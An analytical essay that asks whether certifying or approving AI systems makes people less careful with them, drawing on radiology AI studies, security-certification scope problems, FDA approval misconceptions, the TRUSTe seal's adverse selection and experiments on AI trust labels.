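# Does approval of an AI system make people less careful with it?

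## The claim that approval lowers caution

AI systems increasingly come with *approval*, meaning any public signal that a system met a standard, such as a certificate from a certification body, a regulator's clearance for sale, or a developer's report that the system passed a set of safety tests. Approval should make the use of AI safer by keeping poor systems off the market and giving developers a reason to fix faults. But people who know of the approval might check the system less and so miss the failures that remain.

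Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads chest X-rays and separates the scans it calls normal from those a doctor should examine. The system has a European medical-device certificate. For the first few weeks the radiologists reread every scan. They find almost nothing wrong in the normal pile, the backlog is long, and the product passed its assessment, so by the end of the year they have stopped opening scans from that pile. Then the hospital replaces its X-ray machine. The new images differ slightly from the ones in the assessment, and the software starts to put scans with small tumours in the normal pile, where no doctor checks them.

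A large German study comes close to the hypothetical hospital. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could read mammograms with or without a CE-certified AI product (CE marking indicates that a product complies with EU law). The software tagged over half of the examinations "normal". Radiologists still read those, but in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations the software did not classify.

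The researchers could time readings only in the group with AI, so nobody knows how long the same doctors would have spent on the same images without a tag, and a clear mammogram is probably quicker to read anyway. The tag is also only the software's assessment of one woman's images, whereas the certificate is an approval of the software itself. Every radiologist with the AI viewer had the same certified product on screen, so the study cannot show whether the certificate made any difference.

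### Kinds of approval, and who responds to them

Approvals differ in what they cover. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) distinguishes certificates for an AI application, for the process a company used to develop it, and for the company's whole system of managing AI. A company can also certify itself.

Medicine has its own official signals, which a hospital buyer can easily confuse. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced that ChestLink, its system for reporting on chest X-rays, had its CE mark. As proof it first published the certificate for its quality management system, according to *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a blog post by the consultancy Hardian Health. That certificate covers how the company runs itself. The relevant document was the declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement that the product meets EU law, which Hardian Health later saw and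 found in order. In the United States, Aidoc (2026) announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given its report-drafting software a "breakthrough" designation, and in the same release described another of its products as FDA-cleared. Both signals carry the agency's name, but a breakthrough designation speeds promising devices towards patients without clearing them for sale.

Even a buyer with the right document needs to know its *scope*, meaning the properties, version, configuration and conditions that the approval covered. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* quotes ChestLink's certificate as being for a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting". That phrase gives the device's purpose, but not how often the device misses disease or in which patients. Versions also change. During the German study,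 which ran for under two years, the mammography product went through ten updates, and its maker changed the underlying AI models three times.

Three groups of people respond to an approval. *Users*, such as the radiologists, work with the system's output. *Deployers* are organisations that put a system to use, in this case the hospital, whose managers decide how many doctors look at each scan. *Officials* write and enforce the rules, including whether a doctor must sign each report and how closely a product is monitored after it goes on sale.

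Official permission would let a hospital stop having radiologists check the scans that AI marks as normal, which goes further than a tired radiologist skimming them. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulation permitted it. Under his scheme, according to Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, a radiologist would look at a breast scan only after the AI had flagged it. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, responded that AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. Some research on chest X-rays points the other way. RSNA's *Using AI to exclude pathology on xrays* describes a Danish study in which AI could have reported more than half of the normal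 scans alone, with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice, though the study's researcher wants a prospective test before hospitals adopt the method widely.

Officials can also require human checks on an approved system. Leiden University Medical Centre uses ChestLink, which is certified to report normal chest X-rays autonomously. A physician there still validates the results because Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act require it, according to *Transforming radiology workflows*, a case study on the website of Oxipit, the product's vendor. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that Britain has no framework for who is responsible for errors, and calls for robust surveillance of such products after they reach the market.

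### Trust, reliance, vigilance and checking

"Caution" can refer to several things that can change independently. *Trust* is the belief that a system will do what one needs, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) uses Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. A radiologist who signs off a scan because the software classified it as normal is relying on the software, and this is *overreliance* if the classification was wrong.

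*Vigilance* is readiness to notice that a system is failing. *Checking* is the part of vigilance that an observer could record, such as rereading a scan, auditing a month's results or going through the test report behind the certificate. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) links the two through a fast, involuntary appraisal that people make of every message from an AI system. They weigh the message's source together with its content, and the result determines how much further effort they spend on it, so they examine a claim that looks trustworthy only shallowly. The account concerns AI messages in general, but a certificate is the sort of cue that could make a source look trustworthy.

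In the hospital, trust, reliance, vigilance and checking don't always change together. After the software is certified, the radiologists trust it more but rely on it no more than before, because house rules still require them to reread every normal scan before signing. On an understaffed night, a doctor who has never liked the software accepts its verdicts anyway, relying on it without much trust. Another doctor still opens each normal scan, as the rules require, but no longer expects to find anything, so the log records a check even though the doctor is no longer vigilant. If the managers take normal scans off the worklist, checking stops although the doctors are as alert as ever.

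Studies have found a gap between trust and reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's actual dependence on it. Tausch and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.46, between trust in a financial adviser and how much money people handed over, but the money was imaginary. A survey showing that a certificate raises trust is therefore weak evidence that anyone has stopped checking.

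People can rely too much on an AI system even without an approval. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An approval might add to the credibility that a system gains from correct answers, or it might add nothing. Isolating the effect of approval therefore requires holding the system's track record constant.

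### The argument in four premises

The full argument, that approval can leave people worse off, has four premises:

1. Approval makes a system seem safer.
2. People who think a system safer check it less.
3. The lost checks would have caught failures that the approval did not rule out.
4. That loss exceeds the safety gained through approval.

If approval makes AI systems seem safer, and people then check them less, then approval lowers caution. This leaves open whether the lower caution does any harm, and whether it does more harm than good.

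A fairly simple experiment could test whether approval makes a system seem safer: researchers would randomly show people the same system with or without a certificate and ask how safe they think it is. Clearly higher ratings with the certificate would support the premise, and no difference in a large enough sample would count against it. The closest thing researchers have measured is trust, and the results are mixed. Scharowski (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, reports from a survey of 302 people that labels can raise trust and willingness to use AI, and Almeida, Glaum and Scott (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, conclude that labels increase adoption through trust. But when Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance, a certificate from a well-known German inspection body raised neither trust in an automated adviser nor the sum invested. Wischnewski,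 Krämer and colleagues found that seals generally left trust unchanged, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. The premise may well hold for some issuers and audiences but not others.

Questionnaires can't settle whether people then check less, because that is a question about behaviour. A good experiment would plant errors in a system's output, tell half of the participants about a certificate, and count how many outputs each group verifies and how many errors it catches. If those told about the certificate feel safer but check just as often, the premise is false. Indirect evidence comes from research on risk compensation (taking less care because one feels better protected) and on automation complacency (monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants). The size of any effect matters too. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus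 Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* covers a study in which 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays. AI cut their reading time by only 1.5 seconds per scan, and only where the AI had found nothing.

Losing checks matters only if approved systems still fail and the checks are good enough to find the failures. A system can have a reassuring test figure and still fail. In an emergency-department sample described in the same review, an AI system's all-clear for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was right 99.7% of the time. But only 4 of the 346 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and the AI missed one of them. When a condition is that rare, even a poor system's all-clears will nearly always be right.

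Checking also feels pointless when failures are rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, so a doctor who rereads the ones that software has classed as normal will nearly always agree with it. In the German study, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers that the certified software had missed among 154,891 examinations it had tagged "normal", or about one in 7,700. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had also classed as normal, or about one in 4,300. Perhaps the tag led some doctors in the AI group to overlook a tumour. But these are raw counts of very rare events, and the radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, sometimes after seeing the tag in the worklist, so the women in the two groups may have differed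 from the start.

Better evidence would come from removing checks at random and counting the errors that go undetected. MASAI, a Swedish trial of some 106,000 women, came close to this. For half of the women, AI risk scores determined whether one radiologist or two read the images, while the other half got the standard two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counts the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a screening had missed them and before the next one was due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. This counts against the premise in that setting, but a radiologist still looked at every scan, and the AI also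 marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, which may have compensated for the missing second readings.

Checking less can be the right response to a safer system, because it leaves people more time for the cases that need them. The dispute is over whether people cut their checking by more than the approval warrants.

Even if approval makes people too careless, it need not do more harm than good. Approval may keep dangerous systems away from patients and push developers to repair others, and the harm from lost checks would have to outweigh these benefits. To show that it does, someone would need to compare outcomes with and without approval, including the failures that approval prevented.

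The benefit of approving an AI system is easily confused with the benefit of the system itself. In the German study, the software also alerted radiologists when they passed over an examination that it rated highly suspicious. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while radiologists found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with the 17.6% they estimated for actual practice. But the same software would have found the same tumours without a certificate. The benefit of approval is whatever the assessment added by revealing faults and keeping worse products out of the hospital.

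## What people take an approval to mean

The argument that approval makes people less careful assumes that approval makes a system seem safer. That belief can be reasonable, because a system that passed a proper assessment probably is safer than one that nobody assessed. But people can be wrong about what the assessors established. They may assume that an approval covers parts of the product that nobody examined, that a past result is still current, or that meeting a minimum standard means the product is excellent. Few researchers have studied how people read AI certificates, so most of the evidence comes from security products, medicines and websites.

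### What a security certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, from operating systems to smartcards. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the procedure. The vendor writes a document called the Security Target, which defines the scope of the evaluation and lists the security requirements. The vendor also assembles evidence that the product meets those requirements, and sends everything to a private testing laboratory. The laboratory checks the evidence against the Security Target, then runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. If the product passes, a national certification body issues the certificate.

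The vendor therefore strongly influences what the laboratory tests. It rarely writes the requirements from scratch, since many types of product have a standard template, called a Protection Profile. But in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University in Czechia, explains that "meets the criteria" means the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope defined for the evaluation. The certificate also gives an assurance level, indicating how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product.

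FIPS 140, a narrower American standard, applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encryption, and has four security levels. Suppose a company builds a messaging app around a validated module. The validation covers only the module, so the app could encrypt every message correctly and still leave readable copies on the phone.

### Stretching the scope

According to Bakhtina, buyers commonly assume that a certificate covers the whole product. Her team came across a certified network camera whose evaluation treated the network interface as trusted, so the laboratory probably never tested that interface. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, describe the same camera and quote its certification report, according to which attackers have "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the camera's local network. This is a strong assumption for a device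 designed to be used on a network. They also cite an analysis by Shapiro of a certified version of Windows from 2004. Its evaluation assumed a well-managed community of users with no hostile intentions, which is unrealistic for a computer connected to the internet.

Janovsky and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some vendors deliberately leave weak parts of a product out of an evaluation instead of fixing them. Several vendors argued that vulnerabilities found later were outside the evaluation's scope, and gave their reasons in a document that the public can't read.

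The public documents set out the boundaries, but Bakhtina told Help Net Security that they run to around 100 pages, and that someone unfamiliar with the scheme might need more than an hour to find the version, the configuration and the exclusions. It seems plausible that many buyers don't check. Her account of what buyers assume is based on her experience of the field, and she doesn't cite a survey of them.

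Some people think the FDA approves things that it doesn't. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don’t Really Understand Drug Approvals*, reports on an FDA survey of a nationally representative group of 1,744 adults. About a quarter (24.9%) believed that the agency approves dietary supplements, and almost as many didn't know whether it does. The survey also found that 31% thought the agency approves the drug advertisements aimed at consumers.

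At least in some studies, users of AI seem to draw finer distinctions. Kahdan and colleagues found that for high-risk uses, people considered a certificate for the AI application itself more trustworthy than one for the development process or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, the management certificate worked best, although it is the furthest removed from the product. In Scharowski's interviews, labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about a model's performance were harder to address. If people routinely took a label to cover everything, it should have eased both kinds of worry.

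### Treating a past result as current

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one fixed configuration and usually stays valid for five years. A buyer in the fourth year may be relying on tests of a version that the vendor no longer sells. Bakhtina told Help Net Security that, excluding smartcards, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities her team had matched to certified products became public after the certification date.

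She attributes the figure to her team's 2024 analysis, and the figure matches that in the study by Janovsky and colleagues. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, then wrote software to match the certified products with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of security flaws. The software found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates. Of these vulnerabilities, 59% became public after certification and 41% before. The researchers left out smartcards because that industry rarely reports its flaws to the database.

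The 59% also can't be used as a failure rate for certification. When the researchers checked a sample of the software's matches by hand, 89% were correct. The software counted every part of a product as in scope, so some of the flaws may lie in parts that no laboratory had agreed to examine. The share also depends on how long people have had to look for flaws. Most of the certificates in the study were archived, and people have had fifteen years to find flaws in a product certified fifteen years ago. But a flaw found in an unchanged version of a product was generally there when the laboratory finished its tests, and a buyer who looks only at the certificate won't learn of it.

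The other 41% might worry a buyer more. Many of these products may have been fine, because vendors can patch a known flaw before the evaluation, but the public documents don't show which patches a certified product contains. However, Janovsky and colleagues found a product that was certified with three publicly known vulnerabilities, which the vendor fixed three years later.

News of a flaw can also fail to reach people who depend on a certified product. In June 2017 EU countries received an official memo about a weakness, later known as ROCA, in the way some certified chips generated encryption keys. The memo named two certified products. Estonia's identity cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty software library, and the government didn't learn of the problem from the memo. The government was informed in September, shortly before local elections in which people could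 use the cards to vote online.

AI products can change much faster than identity cards. The mammography software was updated ten times during the German study. Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users for a paper at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, both groups thought that someone should keep monitoring a system after its certification. The experts wanted checks tied to updates, while the lay users preferred an annual review.

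So the lay users didn't believe that one test stays valid forever. Perhaps they pictured an AI system as being like a car, which wears out slowly and needs a yearly inspection, whereas the maker of an AI system can replace it overnight. At the German product's rate, about five updates would arrive between annual reviews. Thirty interviews are too few to show how common either view is.

### Reading a minimum standard as excellence

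According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, to get a drug approved, a manufacturer has to show in a well-controlled trial that patients who took it did better than a control group by a statistically significant margin. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, and even a tiny difference can qualify if enough patients take part. Regulators also weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

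Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, give the example of Rozerem, a sleeping pill. After about 3,500 patients had taken it in studies, the leader of the FDA's review team concluded that its effect was statistically significant but of "marginal clinical significance", and that the patients it was meant for didn't seem to notice any benefit. The FDA approved it anyway. The label, which the company writes and the agency reviews, left these doubts out.

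Many Americans think the FDA's standard for approval is much higher than it is. In a study published in 2011, Schwartz and Woloshin surveyed 2,944 adults from a national research panel. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes their finding that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

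The results of the FDA's later survey were more mixed. Only 25.1% of respondents understood that an approved drug won't necessarily help most of the people who take it, and 17.5% expected such a drug to cure the condition, according to Brennan. Yet more than half knew that the agency approves a drug when its benefits outweigh its risks. The size of the misunderstanding depends a good deal on the question, since someone can know the rule about benefits and risks and still assume that the benefits must be large.

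Schwartz and Woloshin also tested whether a short explanation would help. They asked participants to choose between a cholesterol drug approved only because it lowered cholesterol and one approved because it reduced heart attacks. Some participants first read that improving a measurement such as cholesterol doesn't always make patients healthier. Of these, 71% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59% of those who read no explanation. A second choice was between a newly approved heartburn drug and one approved eight years earlier. Reading that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety raised the share who picked the older drug from 34% to 53%. A third group read the explanations plus advice on which kind of drug to ask for, and chose no differently from the group that read only the explanations.

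Avi Cherla found something similar in a newer randomised survey about cancer drugs. When participants learned that a drug's approval was based on an unvalidated proxy for patients' health, their decisions shifted by 14.6 percentage points.

A sentence or two can therefore correct some of the misreading and change what people choose, at least in an online questionnaire, though almost half of those who read the note about new drugs still picked the newer one. Choosing between two approved drugs is also different from monitoring the one you take, and neither survey measured whether people who overrate FDA approval are slower to notice side effects. The FDA's researchers did worry about this. They found that 42.9% of respondents couldn't correctly say that approved drugs may cause harm, and pointed out that some side effects require a patient to stop the drug or change the dose.

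Buyers can easily make the same mistake with the assurance levels of Common Criteria, by taking a higher level to mean a more secure product. That reading is partly right. Janovsky and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1, between a product's level and the severity of its vulnerabilities, so products at higher levels tended to have less severe flaws. The correlation between level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is practically zero.

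### When a seal attracts the worst sellers

Some seals are a bad sign, so people who trust them make a bigger mistake than reading a minimum standard as excellence. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular websites, some of which carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

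Edelman judged trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, and he discloses that he sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites, entered a new email address into every form it found, and counted the junk mail that each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. TRUSTe's members might have run more complex sites, with more opportunities to fail, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness.

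A little probability theory makes clear when a seal should reassure anyone. Write *t* for "the site is trustworthy" and *s* for "the site has the seal". By Bayes' rule,

P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)].

Seeing the seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site if and only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold it. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this data should have been 97.5% confident in a site before looking for the seal and 94.6% confident after seeing it.

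Economists call the mechanism adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people the other side least wants to deal with, as when bad drivers buy the most insurance. A dubious website has a lot to gain from looking credible. A strict certifier would turn it away, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It also charged members up to $7,999 a year, so every rejection cost it money. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

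A rival programme, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. Three cases are too few to be sure of much, but the result fits the explanation. Strictness may also have limited the programme's reach. It had a backlog, had issued just 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

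TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to change something first. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its customer list only because of a database error, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The last objection has some force, because TRUSTe's website rules didn't restrict spyware or the volume of email, so a site could obey them all and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that users regard such seals as a general sign of good business practice, and so assume they cover more than they do. He is probably right, but he has no survey of users to support this.

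If a seal is worthless, people should eventually learn to ignore it, and then no site would pay for it. Edelman thinks the learning is slow. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, and later members could live off the reputation that those companies had given the seal. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, while 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (He had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.)

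Adverse selection of this kind requires a certificate that is voluntary and easy to get. It is very unlikely with a European medical-device certificate, which every seller needs. It should be weaker where a laboratory spends months on each product, although Janovsky and colleagues point out that vendors pay those laboratories too. Voluntary AI labels are more exposed to it, particularly those that companies can award themselves.

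### Seals that people don't recognise

What people take an approval to mean doesn't matter if they ignore it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, concedes that certification may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough. People may also discount a seal when they don't know who stands behind it. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners about AI labels modelled on the EU's energy labels, and found that trust depended most on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was. One interviewee called the label consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". OwnYourAI reports that in Gaballah's interviews, only one lay user favoured private companies as certifiers, and the experts' trust in a certificate depended on how robust the certification process was. The seals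 that Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues tested also depended on trust in the issuer.

This objection seems right to me for new labels from obscure companies, where the premise probably fails. But it doesn't refute the premise for institutions that people already know and trust, such as the FDA. Even a familiar name may not be enough, as Tausch and colleagues found with the German inspection body's certificate.

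But people who ignore unknown certifiers and believe famous ones will still be misled when a famous one lowers its standards. TRUSTe's seal was the most famous of its kind. Hundreds of firms renewed it every year, and any of them could have tested its effect by showing it to a random half of their visitors. Edelman takes the renewals as a sign that the seal was winning customers over.

Some people are also ready to use a label before they find out who issued it. One software developer told Fischer and colleagues that the big advantage of their label was that it helped him "to land on a decision immediately" and saved a lot of time. He was looking at a prototype that the researchers had generated with their own software, and they had not yet asked him who should vouch for it.

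## Experiments with certified AI systems

Most experiments on AI certificates ask people how much they would trust a system that they never use, and don't count how often people check a system's output. Magdalena Wischnewski and other researchers came closer to measuring caution with an online experiment, presented at CHI 2026, in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers compared certified with uncertified systems and reliable with unreliable ones, and asked participants about their trust and vigilance before and after use.

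The results come from OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an apparently machine-written summary of the paper, so they deserve a little less confidence than figures from the paper itself. Before use, participants rated their trust at 3.53 on average for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones. Average vigilance was 3.67 with the certificate and 3.87 without it. Both differences are in the direction the argument predicts.

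The summary describes them as a 10.65% rise in trust and a 5.2% fall in vigilance, but percentages of a questionnaire score don't mean much, because the scale's numbers are arbitrary. Comparing the differences with the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary, is more useful. Tausch and colleagues used a trust questionnaire from Wischnewski's group, with answers from 1 to 5, and found standard deviations of 0.87 for trust and 0.73 for mistrust. If answers varied about as much in the bacteria experiment, the certificate raised trust by roughly 0.4 standard deviations and lowered vigilance by roughly 0.3. A random participant with the certified system would then be less vigilant than a random participant from the other group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the certificate made no difference.

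That effect is small and based on self-reports. People answered before using the system, so they could only report how watchful they expected to be.

Once participants had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability became the strongest predictor of both. So people seem to start relying on their own experience instead of the certificate fairly quickly, at least when that experience is informative. But in the hospital from the first section, a radiologist who misses a tumour in the "normal" pile may not find out until the patient falls ill, so she could use the system for months without learning anything about the failures that matter most.

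### When a certified system disappoints

Psychologists call it a negative *expectation violation* when something turns out worse than a person expected. People in the bacteria experiment expected more of a certified system, so an unreliable system caused a larger violation if it was certified. Larger violations went along with lower trust afterwards.

This is consistent with the finding that the certificate had no direct effect on trust after use, because the "direct" effect excludes any effect that runs through disappointment. A certificate can still reduce trust in an unreliable system by making its failures more disappointing. However, the link between disappointment and lower trust is only a correlation. The researchers could decide who got a certified system but not who felt disappointed, and people who are suspicious of AI in general might report both more disappointment and less trust.

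Tausch and colleagues expected to find the same backlash in their experiment with an automated financial adviser. Participants decided how much of an imaginary inheritance to hand over to the adviser, then read that five years had passed. Half learned that the adviser had earned 10% a year, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust in the two groups then differed by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large gap, even though participants also read that the state of the market was a reason for the result.

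The certificate made no clear difference to how far trust fell after a loss. Trust fell by somewhat different amounts across the study's four kinds of adviser, one of them human, but no two advisers differed reliably in pairwise comparisons. The researchers suspect that trust in the human fell the most. The certificate result isn't strong evidence against expectation violation, because the certificate hadn't raised trust to begin with, so people may not have expected more of a certified adviser.

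Expectation violation can restore some lost caution, because people become warier of a certified system, but only if they see it fail. An experimenter can make a system fail several times in one sitting, whereas a system that passed a proper assessment may fail once in thousands of cases, and its users may never find out.

### Following correct advice

The most surprising result of the bacteria experiment is that certification helped people use the system well. OwnYourAI reports that participants with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. People who have watched a system make mistakes may start to ignore all its advice, including the advice that is right, and a certificate could persuade them not to give up on it.

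This result is based on relative AI reliance, which researchers usually calculate as how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Its counterpart, relative self-reliance, is the main measure of caution. It is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

Suppose a participant answers twenty cases before seeing the AI's answers. In ten of them she is wrong and the AI is right, and in the other ten the reverse is true. Without a certificate, she switches to the AI's answer in five cases of each kind. With a certificate, she trusts the AI more and switches in eight of each. Her relative AI reliance, the share of the first ten cases in which she switches, rises from 50% to 80%. But she still gets only ten of the twenty cases right, and she now accepts eight wrong answers from the AI instead of five.

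So a rise in relative AI reliance could mean that people have become better at telling good advice from bad, or just that they follow more advice of every kind. OwnYourAI interprets the rise as more appropriate reliance, but doesn't report how the certificate affected people's responses to wrong advice. The finding shows that the certificate affected what people did as well as what they said, but it doesn't show that people avoid over-relying on certified systems.

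### How much labels raise trust in imagined systems

The remaining experiments use scenarios. In an early one, published in 2023, Scharowski used the Swiss sample of 302 people from the first section. Participants chose one high-stakes scenario, such as medical diagnosis or a hiring decision, and one low-stakes scenario, such as route planning. They rated their trust in each AI system and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and then rated the systems again as if they had the label. Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 points in the high-stakes scenarios and 4.6 in the low-stakes ones.

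The paper reports effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51, which it describes as small to medium. Those figures are relative to how much the change in ratings varied from person to person. Relative to the variation in people's original ratings, the effects are about 0.18 to 0.30 standard deviations, which is closer to how one would measure a difference between two separate groups. The effects may also be overstated. Everyone rated the systems before and after seeing the label, so participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, and no group rated the systems twice without a label.

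The label was a real one that the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, had created for digital services in general. To get it, an organisation must pass an audit against 35 criteria. The example under "reliability", one of the label's four headings, is about keeping the service running, though in an AI system the word might sound like a promise of correct answers. Some of the 12 people the researchers interviewed worried that the label could lead to "blind trust" if it came without accuracy figures.

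Almeida and colleagues ran three experiments in which some participants saw a system with a label and others saw one without. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to choose whom to interview. The researchers measured two kinds of trust on scales from 1 to 7: *cognitive trust*, the belief that the system is competent, and *affective trust*, the belief that it means well and has integrity. They also asked whether participants intended to use such systems.

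The table shows how many points higher the average rating was with a label than without one. The "detailed" label lists seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the "simple" one doesn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Second | 232 | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
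| Second | 232 | Detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Third | 846 | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The differences are all in the same direction, but their sizes are hard to reconcile. The first two experiments used the same simple label and scenario and recruited people the same way, through social media, yet the gain in cognitive trust was more than twice as large in the second. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two gains are far apart. The third experiment probably deserves the most weight because it had by far the largest sample, which the researchers recruited to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Its gains were about two thirds of a standard deviation for cognitive trust and somewhat less than half of one for intention to use.

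Even those figures may overstate the effect a small logo on a product page would have. Participants who saw the label in the third experiment also read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. A minute later they had to say whether the system was competent, so their answers partly reflect whether they believed what they had just read.

The gain in affective trust is odder. One of the statements used to measure it was "MyJob cares about my well-being", which an audit probably couldn't establish about software that sorts job applications. Perhaps people who approve of a system tend to agree with every positive statement about it. But participants may also have assumed that the certificate covered more than it did, as buyers of security products often do.

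Almeida and colleagues had expected labels to matter more when more was at stake. In the third experiment, some participants rated systems for job or university applications, and others rated systems that recommend music or television series. Participants did see the job and university applications as more consequential, but the label raised trust and intention to use by about the same amount in both settings. The researchers suggest that people assume the certifiers have already taken the higher risks into account.

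If people's behaviour followed the same pattern, a label would reduce their caution about as much when a mistake could lose someone a job as when it could only lead to a bad song. Scharowski found larger gains in trust in the high-stakes scenarios, but trust started lower there and had more room to rise. In both studies the label raised trust even in high-stakes scenarios, where overtrust would do the most damage.

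### Trust in systems without a label

Labels can also change how people see the systems that don't have one, which economists and marketing researchers call a *spillover* effect. In the third experiment, one group rated a labelled system and an unlabelled one, while the other group rated two unlabelled systems. People who had seen the labelled system rated the unlabelled one 0.30 points lower for competence, and their intention to use it was 0.29 points lower. The drop in affective trust was smaller and could have been due to chance.

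Approving one system may also make people warier of others. This could make up for some of the caution they lose with the approved one, but whether the wariness is justified depends on why the other systems have no label. Almeida and colleagues point out that certification may be slow or favour some companies, in which case users would distrust good systems that have not yet been certified.

The wording of the third experiment makes its main result harder to interpret. Participants in the comparison group read that some AI systems had received a label for trustworthiness and that this one "has not received a certification label". The researchers had a good reason to include this, since it made sure both groups knew that such labels existed. But the difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of seeing a certified system with the effect of being told that a system lacks certification.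 If people took the sentence to mean that the system had failed an assessment, much of the difference could come from distrust of that system rather than added trust in the certified one.

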